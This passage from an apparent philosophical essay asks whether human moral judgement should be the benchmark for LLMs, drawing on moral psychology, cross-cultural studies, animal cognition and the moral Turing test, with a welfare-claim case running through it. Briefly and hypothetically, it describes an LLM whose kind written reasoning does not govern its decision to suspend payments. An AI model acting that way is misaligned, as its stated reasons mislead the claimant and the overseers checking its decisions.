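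This suits the claimant's case, where one sensible official might continue the payments and another might suspend them until a doctor's note arrived. It also avoids having to give the correct answer to every dilemma. But Nagel's objection to relying on human agreement applies here too. A slaveholding society might have passed a model that carefully defended slavery and failed one that called for immediate abolition.

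Lazar himself raises a different worry. The libertarian view that morality requires little more than leaving other people alone is reasonable, though perhaps unpleasant. It may be tolerable in a neighbour, but not in an AI system far more powerful than any person. Developers could instead give such a system a more demanding morality, but Lazar calls this building a "loving machine god" and thinks it should terrify anyone who does not share the system's idea of the good. He would rather treat a very powerful AI as liberals treat the state, by limiting its power and requiring it to justify its actions in terms that the people subject to it could not reasonably reject.

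### Whether a competent machine should decide

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) holds that moral agency does not require consciousness, so she allows that a machine with all these abilities could be a genuine moral agent even if it felt nothing. She also asks whether people should let such a machine make moral decisions.

Semler considers a principle she calls Indifference, which holds that there is never a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one as the decision-maker. The principle has some appeal because a patient has no reason to insist on one of two equally good human doctors, and insisting on a human doctor over an equally good machine looks like prejudice in favour of one's own species.

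Semler rejects Indifference, although she does not claim that people decide better. She points out that the machine, unlike a human decision-maker, cannot be harmed or wronged, and that in place of felt emotions it has at most states that serve the same function. She argues that these differences matter for decisions that involve relationships and for some forms of responsibility. For example, a woman deciding whether doctors should keep treating her dying father decides partly as his daughter. She is losing him, and a machine would not be, even if it weighed the medical evidence as well as she did.

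It is less clear what Semler's argument implies for the benefits office, where the claimant has no relationship with whoever opens her letter. She might still want a person to decide, because a caseworker who wrongly stopped her payments could be sorry about it, though she might care more about getting the money before her rent is due.

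## The view that people are too flawed and too varied to be the standard

Some philosophers and psychologists think that people reason too badly about morality, and disagree too much, to be the standard for machines. For example, a claimant who insists on a human caseworker may get one who dislikes her accent. Most of the evidence for this view comes from experiments on how people make moral judgments.

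### Kohlberg's stages

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began interviewing boys from around Chicago about moral dilemmas, and he and his colleagues interviewed many of the boys again every few years for two decades. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and the chemist who sells it refuses to lower the price or let him pay later. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug, and why.

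Lawrence Kohlberg asked boys whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored their explanations rather than their verdicts. A boy who said Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison was at the first of six stages, and so was a boy who said Heinz should steal because he would get into trouble if he let his wife die. Boys at the fourth stage talked about the need for everyone to obey the law. At the highest stages, people appealed to principles they would apply to anyone, such as the value of a human life, even when those principles conflicted with the law. The boys generally moved up the stages in order, but few got close to the highest stage.

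Kohlberg identified mature human moral reasoning by the ability to justify a verdict with general principles. An LLM could easily appear to meet this standard, because it could write several good paragraphs about the value of life regardless of how it reached its verdict.

The scale also gives lower scores to people from collectivist cultures, who more often justify their verdicts by social conventions than by abstract principles. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* discusses two explanations. Kohlberg shared the view that less education and rigid social structures hold these people back. His critics reply that he mistook a Western way of arguing for the highest form of moral reasoning, and that other moralities are just as sophisticated. Both explanations predict the lower scores, so the scores are not evidence for one over the other.

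### Haidt and the search for reasons

Jonathan Haidt thinks Kohlberg paid too much attention to explanations. In a 2001 paper he argued that people usually sense at once that something is wrong and look for reasons afterwards. His best-known evidence comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), which reports interviews with a small group of American students about a story.

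In the story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Only 20% of the students said this was acceptable. When the others mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many ended up saying they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew it was. By the end of the interview, the share who found it acceptable had risen only to 32%.

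If Haidt is right, people typically have a quick intuition and then defend it. An LLM that first decided to stop the claimant's payments and then justified the decision would be reasoning much as people do. An office that required the LLM's stated reasons to be its real ones would be holding it to a higher standard than the caseworkers.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students did have reasons and that the interviewer had talked them out of giving those reasons. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's claims were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that Julie and Mark would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that nothing bad would come of it.

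Royzman and colleagues repeated the interview with 28 other students. Of the 21 who disapproved, none changed their minds, and 15 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. They looked as dumbfounded as Haidt's students. But all 21 also said they did not believe the act would be free of bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the mismatch, most explained that they had felt pressed to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to assume that nobody would be harmed.

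A third study looked for people who had no reason to disapprove. Over several weeks, 53 students judged the story and said whether they believed the act was harmless and whether breaking a moral norm can be wrong when it harms nobody. Fourteen believed the act was harmless and thought that harmless acts are acceptable. Four of them had still condemned Julie and Mark, so the researchers interviewed them. One explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. Two saw the inconsistency and resolved it, one by changing her verdict and the other by giving up her principle. The last stuck to his verdict and could not, or would not, resolve the conflict.

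This is strong evidence that Haidt's interviews exaggerated how often people have no reasons, but weaker evidence that people's reasons came before their verdicts. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer that an act is harmful because they already think it wrong. Suppose a student is revolted by the story and therefore expects Julie and Mark to regret what they did. She sincerely believes the act was harmful, but that belief did not produce her verdict, which is roughly what Haidt said about reasons.

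### Greene's two processes

In the trolley problem, people are more willing to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five than to save the five by pushing someone into its path. Joshua Greene attributes the difference to two mental processes. The thought of pushing someone triggers a quick, negative emotional response, while slower reasoning favours saving more lives. The emotional response is weaker when people consider diverting the trolley, so the slower reasoning usually determines their judgment.

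In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged dilemmas of both kinds. Areas associated with emotion were more active when the harm was close and personal. In a later experiment, the researchers had people watch for a particular digit on a screen while judging the dilemmas. The distraction slowed the people who approved of sacrificing someone, but not those who refused, which suggests that approving takes more effort. The brain scans are harder to interpret, since an area active during emotion may also be active during other kinds of thinking.

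On Greene's account, human moral judgement typically involves a conflict between quick emotional reactions and calculation. A machine that only counted lives would lack those reactions. Greene might not always consider this a loss, because he thinks they are poor guides to unfamiliar problems.

Slow thinking does not always favour calculation, though. PsyPost's *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, in which some people thought about their reasons and others relied on their intuitions. Those who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms, including the norm against causing harm. This result is hard to explain if deliberation works mainly by adding up consequences.

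### Philosophers and the wording of the question

Evaluators who distrust ordinary people's moral judgments might use experts' judgments as the standard instead. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether professional philosophers' judgments were steadier than other people's. They found that the order in which philosophers read the cases changed their answers about as much as it changed everyone else's.

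Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the trolley scored 3.2 on average when it came first, but 4.2 when it followed a case of pushing someone into the trolley's path or dropping them there through a trapdoor. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average rating of the same act went from mildly good to mildly bad depending on the order of the questions.

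The researchers also tested framing, which means describing the same options in different words. In one story, a disease is going to kill 800 people. Some participants read that programme A would save 200 of them, while programme B had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Both programmes save 200 people on average. Other participants read that 600 people would die under programme A. Across this story and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned people saved, and 79% when they mentioned people dying. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

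Half the participants were told to think of other ways to describe each case and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order and wording of the cases affected them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems did no better. The Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects.

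The philosophers may have had better reasons than this suggests. David Mandel has argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make programme A more attractive under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then matter just as much in the second story a person reads, but answers to that story moved closer to an even split.

The order effect is easier to defend, because treating similar cases alike is usually a virtue in a moral reasoner. Someone who has just condemned pushing one person to save five may notice that diverting the trolley also kills one to save five, and rate diverting lower to match. Participants gave pushing and diverting the same rating 45% of the time when pushing came first, but 24% of the time when diverting came first. But if these people had read the questions in the other order, they would have given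 the two actions a different matching rating, or ratings that didn't match.

The philosophers' principles may be steadier than their verdicts. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases changed the share of philosophers who endorsed the doctrine of double effect by 16 percentage points. The doctrine holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the later study the difference was 3 points, which could easily be chance.

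If caseworkers are like philosophers in this respect, shuffling the thousand old files might change the benefits office's answer key. So might asking whether each claimant should "lose" her payments rather than "keep" them.

### Forty million decisions about crashes

People in different places also give different verdicts. The largest body of evidence comes from the Moral Machine, an online game about driverless cars whose brakes have failed. In each round, the player chooses whether the car stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

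The crashes varied in nine ways, including the number of people on each side, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. For each feature, the researchers calculated how much it changed a character's chance of survival, averaging over everything else:

effect of youth = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old)

The result for youth was 0.49, roughly what it would be if players saved the young in 75% of such crashes and the old in 25%. The strongest of the nine preferences were for saving young people, more people, and humans rather than pets. Yet the first official guidelines on the subject, which a German commission proposed in 2017, prohibit choosing between people by age. Awad and colleagues warn of a backlash the first time a car sacrifices children, though they do not say that governments must follow the players' preferences.

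The researchers scored each of the 130 countries with at least 100 players on the nine preferences. They rescaled the scores so that each preference counted equally, then grouped the countries with the most similar scores into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists largely of Latin American countries and some with historical ties to France. Players in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for saving the young, and players in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets.

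The clusters can make disagreement look deeper than it is. The rescaled scores show how far each country is from the average, so two countries may land in different clusters even though most players in both would save the child. Sample sizes also range from barely a hundred people in some countries to more than 448,000 in one. The players were volunteers with internet access, mostly young, male and college-educated, so they do not represent their countries.

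The game's choices are also unlike most moral decisions. Players knew exactly who would die, and a player who thought that age and status should make no difference still had to kill someone. Players didn't have to give reasons, so the data contain only their verdicts, although researchers have since used them to grade language models.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) found more agreement in a study with fewer dilemmas, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, which collected 70,000 responses to three trolley problems. People in every country ranked the three in the same order of acceptability, but countries differed in how many people accepted each sacrifice. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* points out that acceptance was lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones, and that a shared ranking does not by itself prove that it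 comes from basic features of the human mind.

### Whether intentions matter everywhere

Most research on moral judgement has used people from rich Western countries, who usually blame someone much less for an accident than for a deliberate harm. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people elsewhere do the same. The researchers told stories to 322 people in Los Angeles, the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa, and eight small communities of foragers, herders or gardeners. In the stories, a man hit somebody, took a bag, poisoned a well or ate a forbidden food, either on purpose or by accident. Some versions instead gave him a motive to do it or not to do it.

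Overall, the odds of a judgement one step harsher on a five-point scale were five times higher when the person had acted intentionally or with a motive. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Barrett and colleagues detected no overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. In some places, people judged a man who had poisoned a well by mistake about as harshly as one who had done it deliberately.

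People agreed more about excuses. In virtually every society, they were much more lenient if the man had struck someone in self-defence or because the person was blocking his way to a bucket he needed to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes excused a lot in Los Angeles but nothing on Yasawa. The attacker's sincere belief in hitting weak people to toughen them up did not make people more lenient in any society.

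In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue that societies differ mostly in which wrongs they judge by intention. Although Barrett led the earlier study, they disagree that some societies ignore what people were thinking. In Madagascar, for example, many people believe that incest brings disaster whether or not the couple knew they were related. But the same people distinguish between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident, which calls for an apology and repayment, and killing it on purpose, which leads to a village assembly and punitive damages. Americans also accept that a driver can deserve a speeding ticket without having meant to speed.

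This makes the cultural evidence less worrying for the benefits office. The claimant's excuse is more like the man's need to reach the bucket than a mistake about a well, and people nearly everywhere in the study accepted that need as an excuse. But a society could still treat deadlines as Americans treat speed limits, and its caseworkers' judgments would then set a different standard for the algorithm.

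### Ideal observers, advisers and equilibrium

These findings most weaken the case for using human verdicts as an answer key, because the answers would depend on who the judges were and how the questions were phrased. They also make typical human reasoning a doubtful model for a machine's reasoning. But humans remain the undisputed examples of moral agents, since others can still hold a philosopher responsible even if reading the word "die" changes her answer.

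One response is to use an ideal person as the standard instead of real people. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is wrong if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine every experience. It has no stake in the matter and no special feelings for anyone involved. It is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. In the claimant's case, it would know whether her income had changed and what the month was like for her, and it would not care about her accent. A choice of words could hardly sway it, since it would already have imagined the outcome under every description.

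Nobody can consult such an observer. Firth's last condition also brings back the variety that the others were supposed to remove, because normal people in Los Angeles and on Yasawa might react differently to the same accident. Richard Brandt objected that two observers could meet Firth's conditions and still disagree.

In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a more modest version, the artificial moral adviser. A user would enter her moral principles, and the software would gather the facts relevant to her decision and identify the option that best fits those principles. Someone who wants to avoid cruelty to animals but also support local farmers could ask it what to buy for dinner. Unlike Firth's observer, the adviser would need only the relevant facts and could give different advice to users with different principles.

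The software adviser could correct for people's ignorance, tiredness and favouritism, but not for their bad principles. If a caseworker thought that foreigners deserved less, it would consistently help him treat them badly. The designers could rule such principles out, but then he would be relying on their morality. The principles he gave the software might also depend on which cases he had been thinking about when it asked for them. Critics add that people who hand over their moral reasoning may get worse at it.

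Another approach starts from the judgements people already make and tries to improve them. Rawls's method is to adjust principles and verdicts to fit each other, with the goal of reaching what he called reflective equilibrium. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) proposes turning this method into a procedure that researchers could partly carry out with algorithms.

Their main example is the allocation of donated kidneys. Researchers first write down a principle, such as giving kidneys to as many patients as possible. Several ways of matching donors to patients may reach the same total, so the researchers study which features ordinary people think should break the tie, and give those features weights. Suppose the resulting program favours patients in better general health. The researchers run it on patient data and find that it disadvantages poor people, who have other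 illnesses more often because they are poor. Most people would judge this unfair, so the researchers look for the principle behind that judgement, add it to the program and test it again. They stop when the principles fit a representative set of moral intuitions.

The benefits office could treat its risk score this way. It would discover that the score penalises people who move to nurse a relative, ask whether that is acceptable, and change the calculation. This is better than treating either the score or the caseworkers' first reactions as final.

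However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest that the end point may depend on which case people consider first. A group that first considers pushing someone in front of a trolley may then revise its view of diverting the trolley, while a group that starts with diverting may see no need to. Both groups could end up with views that are consistent but different from each other's. Someone also has to decide whose intuitions are representative.

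### Whether people correct one another

Defenders of the human standard can reply that these ideals come from human judgements. People decided that an observer with no stake in a case would judge it better because they had seen what happens when officials decide their friends' cases. The complaint that wording shouldn't affect a verdict also relies on a standard that people hold, presumably including the philosophers whom the wording influenced.

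Experiments on individuals also miss much of how moral reasoning works. Haidt himself thinks that reasons matter more between people than in a person's private thinking, because someone else's argument can make a person see a case differently. Two of the students Royzman and colleagues interviewed revised their views once somebody showed them an inconsistency. Outside the laboratory, colleagues, opponents and appeal courts often point out inconsistencies. On this view, a machine should be compared with human practice, including all its checks, rather than with one person answering a questionnaire alone.

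The reply is a good one, but it depends on the practice. Adding people does not remove an error they share. Most philosophers chose the gamble when they read about people dying, and most rejected it when they read about people being saved, so a large panel voting on the disease case would almost certainly reverse itself when the wording changed. To avoid this, it would need a member who restated the options the other way and asked why the answer should be different. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changing how choices are presented, training people with feedback and giving them social support may reduce bias better than telling individuals to reflect. Judges' sentences for similar crimes still vary even though there are appeal courts above them.

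Human practice can also take a long time to correct an error, and the people harmed sometimes have no say. An appeal helps a claimant only if she knows she can make one and the person deciding it reads her letter.

An LLM can be part of such a practice too. A caseworker could check its decisions, and it could check his, perhaps by describing the case in the words he had not used. The office should then compare the whole arrangement with its current one, including how often each corrects its mistakes. The office would lose much of the benefit if the same LLM decided both the case and the appeal, since whatever made it overlook the dying father the first time might do so again.

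## What would make a feature of moral reasoning distinctively human?

People who want machines to meet a human standard usually have some feature of human moral reasoning in mind, such as guilt, practical wisdom or the ability to answer a complaint. When they call it distinctively human, they could mean that only humans have it, that humans typically have it, or that nothing can be a moral agent without it, and a feature can fit one of these meanings but not another.

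A feature can be typical of humans, unique to them or essential to moral agency without being all three. Blushing is typical of humans and probably unique to them, and Darwin called it the most human of all expressions. But some people never blush, and nobody thinks this makes them less responsible for what they do. Writing books about ethics is unique to humans but not typical, since hardly anyone does it. Favouring relatives is typical of humans, but ground squirrels do it too, and it is a fault in an official who decides benefit claims. Memory is essential to a moral agent, who could not keep a promise without it, but it is not unique to humans, since crows remember where they hid their food.

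Whether a feature is unique to humans also depends on which other species exist. Suppose Neanderthals made promises and complained when someone broke one. Promising would then have become unique to our species when the last Neanderthal died, even though promising itself had not changed.

### A dilemma for the human standard

Suppose a critic says that the benefits office's LLM cannot be a moral agent because it lacks some distinctively human feature. If the feature is essential to moral agency, anything that had it would meet the requirement, human or not, so the critic could drop the word "human" without weakening the argument. If humans merely happen to have the feature, the critic still has to explain what goes wrong without it. For example, no claimant has lost money because the LLM cannot blush.

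Véliz avoids this problem because she argues that moral agency requires feeling, without claiming that feeling is distinctively human. Many animals feel pleasure and pain. People who hold companies responsible likewise reject the idea that a responsible agent needs a human body.

A merely human feature can still matter for a particular purpose. A widower may want to talk to someone who has also lost a wife. A happily married friend cannot replace that person, however good his advice, but he is no less a moral agent.

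### Humans as the only clear example

A defender of the human standard could reply that nobody knows which features are essential, and that adult humans are the only beings we are sure can reason morally. So it might seem safest to require a machine to resemble them as closely as possible.

Biologists face a similar problem, because all the life they know of is on Earth. When they look for life elsewhere, they start with places with water, since every known organism needs it. But if they found something that fed, reproduced and evolved, they would not refuse to call it alive just because it had no DNA.

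Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give much the same answer about LLMs. They accept that researchers have to begin by looking for abilities like our own, but they treat the human version of an ability as a guide to what to look for, not a list of necessary conditions. They also warn against putting facts about the brain into the definition of an ability, because a silicon machine would then lack the ability by definition and no experiment could show otherwise.

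The defender's reply works better as a point about evidence. When a new caseworker gives sensible answers at an interview, the office can assume, among other things, that she will think much the same way when she starts work. Millière and Rathkopf point out that psychologists' methods rely on such assumptions about people, and that nobody knows whether the assumptions hold for LLMs. The same answers are therefore weaker evidence of competence when they come from an LLM. That is a reason to test the LLM more thoroughly, but not to decide in advance that it must fail.

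Differences between people help to show which features matter. Some people never blush, and psychopaths feel little guilt. But every human has a living body and has had a childhood, so comparing people with one another cannot show whether a moral agent needs either. Lazar observes that only one kind of morally competent agent has ever existed, and that philosophers devised their theories for a world with no other moral reasoners. He asks, for example, whether a machine that made competent moral judgements without feeling anything would be a counterexample to sentimentalism.

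### What other animals can do

Scientists and philosophers argued about animals in much the same way before they argued about machines. The primatologist Frans de Waal described how chimpanzees console each other after fights, sometimes by putting an arm around the loser. In a 2003 experiment, Sarah Brosnan and de Waal gave capuchin monkeys a piece of cucumber each time they handed back a token. The monkeys usually accepted it, but often refused once they saw a neighbour get a grape for the same task. Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result, and some think the monkeys are disappointed at missing a grape they can see, rather than offended by unfair treatment.

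De Waal regarded empathy and a dislike of unequal treatment as building blocks of morality, but he did not claim that apes have all of morality. If he was right, part of what people rely on in moral reasoning is much older than humanity. Unlike a chimpanzee, the office's LLM can discuss fairness at length, but there is no good evidence that it minds being cheated or that anyone's distress troubles it. If a moral agent needs these building blocks, chimpanzees are closer to being moral agents than the LLM is.

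Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, argues that biologists who find the beginnings of morality in animals' kindness have missed normative self-government, the capacity to be moved to do something by the thought that one ought to do it. A hungry dog may leave a sandwich alone because it fears its owner. A hungry clerk can ask himself whether his hunger justifies eating a colleague's sandwich, decide that it doesn't, and leave it for that reason. Korsgaard thinks only the clerk governs himself in this way, though both behave alike.

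Her objection, as Mihailov explains, is to accounts that define morality by results such as helping, sharing and reconciliation. It also applies to some easy arguments for moral machines. An app that splits restaurant bills produces equal shares more reliably than any ape does, but nobody would call it moral.

Korsgaard thinks non-rational animals lack this capacity, but her description of it doesn't mention any species. To have it, the office's LLM would need some tendency to suspend the payments, and would then need to ask whether the guidance's silence is a good enough reason to do so, conclude that it isn't, and continue the payments because of that conclusion. LLMs can easily write text of this kind. On the run where the LLM writes kindly about the father and then suspends the payments, the text plainly does not govern the action. On the other runs, someone would have to find out whether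 the conclusion caused the decision or only accompanied it.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello looks to cooperation for what sets humans apart. As Freire and colleagues summarise his view, shared intentions, cooperation and learning from one's culture shaped human thinking. Two people share an intention when they do something together, such as carrying a sofa upstairs, and both understand that they are doing it together. In one experiment by Tomasello's group, pairs of three-year-olds worked together to pull some toys within reach, and one child ended up with more than the other. The luckier child often evened out the split, and did so more often than when the children had not worked together. Chimpanzees did not share more after working together.

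Tomasello thinks early humans depended on partners to find food, and so came to believe that each partner had an equal claim to it. They also began to hold each other to their shared plans. On this account, to reason morally as humans do, an LLM would have to be a partner to the people it deals with. If it agreed with the claimant to wait for a doctor's note and then stopped her payments, it would have to recognise that it had let her down.

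Tomasello explains people's concern for fairness by the way early humans depended on each other. Something that doesn't depend on anyone in that way would have difficulty developing the concern as they did, but it might develop it differently. People probably developed arithmetic to keep track of goods and debts, but a child can learn it without having either.

Gudmunsen compares bees, chimpanzees and humans to work out how responsiveness to moral reasons evolved, in the hope that artificial organisms could evolve it too. He would like the result to be unlike us, because consulting more people to correct a bias that all humans share is "like trying to dry yourself with a wet towel". LLMs seem poorly suited to correcting such biases, since they learned from human writing and probably picked up many of them. If an alien reasoner disagreed with us about right and wrong, we would still have to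 work out which of us was mistaken.

### Seeing a person, or refusing to see an ability

People can misjudge a machine by anthropomorphizing it, or reading human traits into it. Freire and colleagues call seeing a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", because it resembles seeing faces in clouds. The kind paragraph about the claimant's father is the sort of text that produces this impression.

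*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a survey in which 975 participants rated 26 entities, some of them AI systems. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, but they rated a self-driving Tesla as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. Véliz thinks that nothing can be responsible without feeling, so she would agree with them about the chatbot but not about the car.

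The opposite mistake is anthropocentric bias, which is denying that a machine has an ability because the machine lacks the human form of it, or holding the machine to a standard that humans do not meet. Millière and Rathkopf describe one version in which researchers assume that a machine that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. In one study they discuss, people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

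Moral tests can be unfair in the same way. Making a model answer at once, without reasoning first, is like making a student do long division in her head. But help can also spoil the test. Jin and colleagues found that InstructGPT recognised exceptions better after answering questions about a rule's purpose. Those questions remove an obstacle if the test is whether the model can apply a purpose to a case, but they give away part of the answer if the test is whether it would think of the purpose by itself. Millière and Rathkopf treat a difficulty as a distraction only when it is independent of the ability under test, so testers have to decide which ability they are testing.

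Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a machine's method because people use a different one. A program can add if it has learned a general method, even one no human uses, but not if it only looks up memorised sums. Similarly, the LLM might pick out the father's illness by a process quite unlike a caseworker's, and the important question would be whether it also worked on new letters.

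Millière and Rathkopf's account of bias does not refute Véliz, because they call reasoning biased only when it lacks adequate justification, and she gives an argument for why feeling matters. They also want researchers to ignore what a system is made of. That is sensible when judging whether a system can add, but Véliz suspects that feeling requires a biological body, so she would deny that researchers can ignore the material when judging moral agency.

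### Comparing machines with an ideal person

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term anthropofabulation for the bias of judging animals and machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Critics of AI complain that machines need far more practice than people. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at the board game Go, it had played over 100 million matches against versions of itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that human learning involves more examples than common sense supposes. A child who sees at once that a new kind of teasing is cruel has probably had years of adults telling her to be kind. Buckner also argues that human decisions are opaque too, and that people often find ways to get a reward without solving the problem it was for.

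He was writing mainly about recognising images and playing games, but the same thing happens with morality. Someone who compares the LLM with a caseworker who reads every letter, asks what the deadline is for and imagines what the claimant's month is like has chosen a very good caseworker, and has overlooked the equally human one who leaves the letter unopened on a Friday afternoon.

Anthropomorphism and anthropocentric bias can both come from assuming that a machine works as a person does. Someone who assumes this may be too impressed when the machine passes a test originally meant for humans and too dismissive when it fails. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) criticises the assumption that LLMs should take such tests.

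### Whether the standard moves when machines meet it

Defenders of machines often complain that people change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Something similar happened with animals. Many people thought only humans made tools until 1960, when Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees stripping leaves from twigs to fish for termites. Korsgaard accepts that discoveries about animals have ruled out many of the traits traditionally proposed as distinctively human.

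Some evidence suggests that people change what they consider distinctively human as machines improve. Stanford's business school reports an experiment in which about 800 people read an article about either AI or trees. Those who read about AI rated personality, morality and relationships as more essential to being human. *Defending humankind* describes four experiments on art, with 1,708 participants in total. People liked the same work less when it was labeled as AI-made, and the effect was stronger among those who believed that only humans are creative.

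But people who have a motive for changing a standard may also have a good reason. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when he could not see anyone who knew the answer. The horse had been watching for small movements that people made when he reached the right number. Pfungst's stricter test was fair because he could explain how a horse might pass the old test without being able to add, and because a child who could add would pass the new one.

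People who revise a standard for machines may simply dislike the result if they cannot explain how a machine could pass the old test without having the ability it was meant to measure. If competent people would fail the new test, it measures something else. A standard is also easier to defend if it is older than the machine. Korsgaard, for example, took the idea of normative self-government from Kant rather than inventing it to exclude chimpanzees.

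Descartes' standard is a harder case. According to Freire and colleagues, he held that the only reliable outward sign of thought was using words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances, which he believed no machine could do. LLMs now do it much of the time. Someone could reply that LLMs can produce the sign without the thought because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, a method Descartes never considered. That reply begins an explanation like Pfungst's, but Pfungst could also predict when Hans would fail. People who think that LLMs only imitate thought should likewise try to predict when LLMs will fail.

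### Two claims that have dated

When Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, she was discussing the goals people give machines. A self-driving car cannot decide to enjoy the countryside when its owner needs to get to work, and a killer robot cannot become a pacifist. An LLM that changes its verdict after reading a claimant's letter may still have the goal of deciding claims. So Véliz's claim is out of date if it is about verdicts, but less clearly so if it is about goals. If she now insists on feeling, she isn't moving the standard, because the need for feeling was the main claim of the same paper.

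However, Véliz did make a testable prediction, which was that no machine without sentience would be able to identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. She argued this partly on the grounds that programmers can give a machine only rough substitutes for moral reasons. For example, a machine told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children until somebody added an exception. Today's chatbots can handle this case without anyone writing the exception.

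If LLMs keep handling such cases well and nobody finds evidence that they feel anything, Véliz could admit the prediction was wrong and still hold that an unfeeling machine is not responsible for what it does. She could also point to cases LLMs get wrong. But if she said that no response counts as adequate unless the machine feels something, the prediction could never fail, and the complaint about a moving standard would be fair.

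Lazar used to think that humans were the only thinking beings that could perceive morally relevant facts, but he changed his mind. In April 2025, his group gave people and LLMs twelve written cases to analyse. Judges who did not know who had written each analysis rated the LLMs' at least as highly as the people's. The LLMs did somewhat worse when the researchers padded the cases with irrelevant detail. Twelve cases are very few, but in a later test with 1,000 cases, such detail made little difference to which features the models identified.

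Lazar does not conclude that machines notice everything people do. Whoever writes a case down has already done most of the noticing, so his group has also tried showing models first-person videos. Both tests measure the ability to notice what matters, so the videos do not move the standard again, even though they are a harder test than the written one the models passed. The objection to written tests also applies to people, since a social worker might do well on written cases and still miss the bruises on a child in front of her.

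The benefits office could avoid changing its standard after the test by writing down beforehand what the LLM has to notice and in what kind of file. If the LLM then found the father's illness on page forty, among the claimant's bus receipts, the office could no longer say that only a human would have noticed it. The office might still have good reason not to use the LLM, for instance if it gave a different verdict on the next run.

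## Does agreeing with people show moral reasoning?

The simplest standard the office could write down beforehand is that the LLM should answer as people do. To check this, the office could ask readers whether they can tell the LLM's decisions from a caseworker's, ask which decisions they prefer, or count how often the LLM and the caseworker agree. Researchers have tried all three tests on language models, and the models have often done well. But a system that had only learned what people usually say might also do well.

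### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted it to morality in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). In their moral Turing test, the judge asks only about right and wrong, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably identify it. One advantage of the test is that philosophers do not have to agree on a moral theory before running it. Allen and his co-authors also described a version in which the judge reads accounts of what the person and the machine did, since someone can talk well about morality and behave badly.

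A machine could fail this test by behaving better than people do. If caseworkers sometimes snap at claimants and the LLM never does, a judge will soon learn to tell which one is the LLM. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says which of the two is morally better, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person. They recognized that even this might be too low a standard, because people often behave badly.

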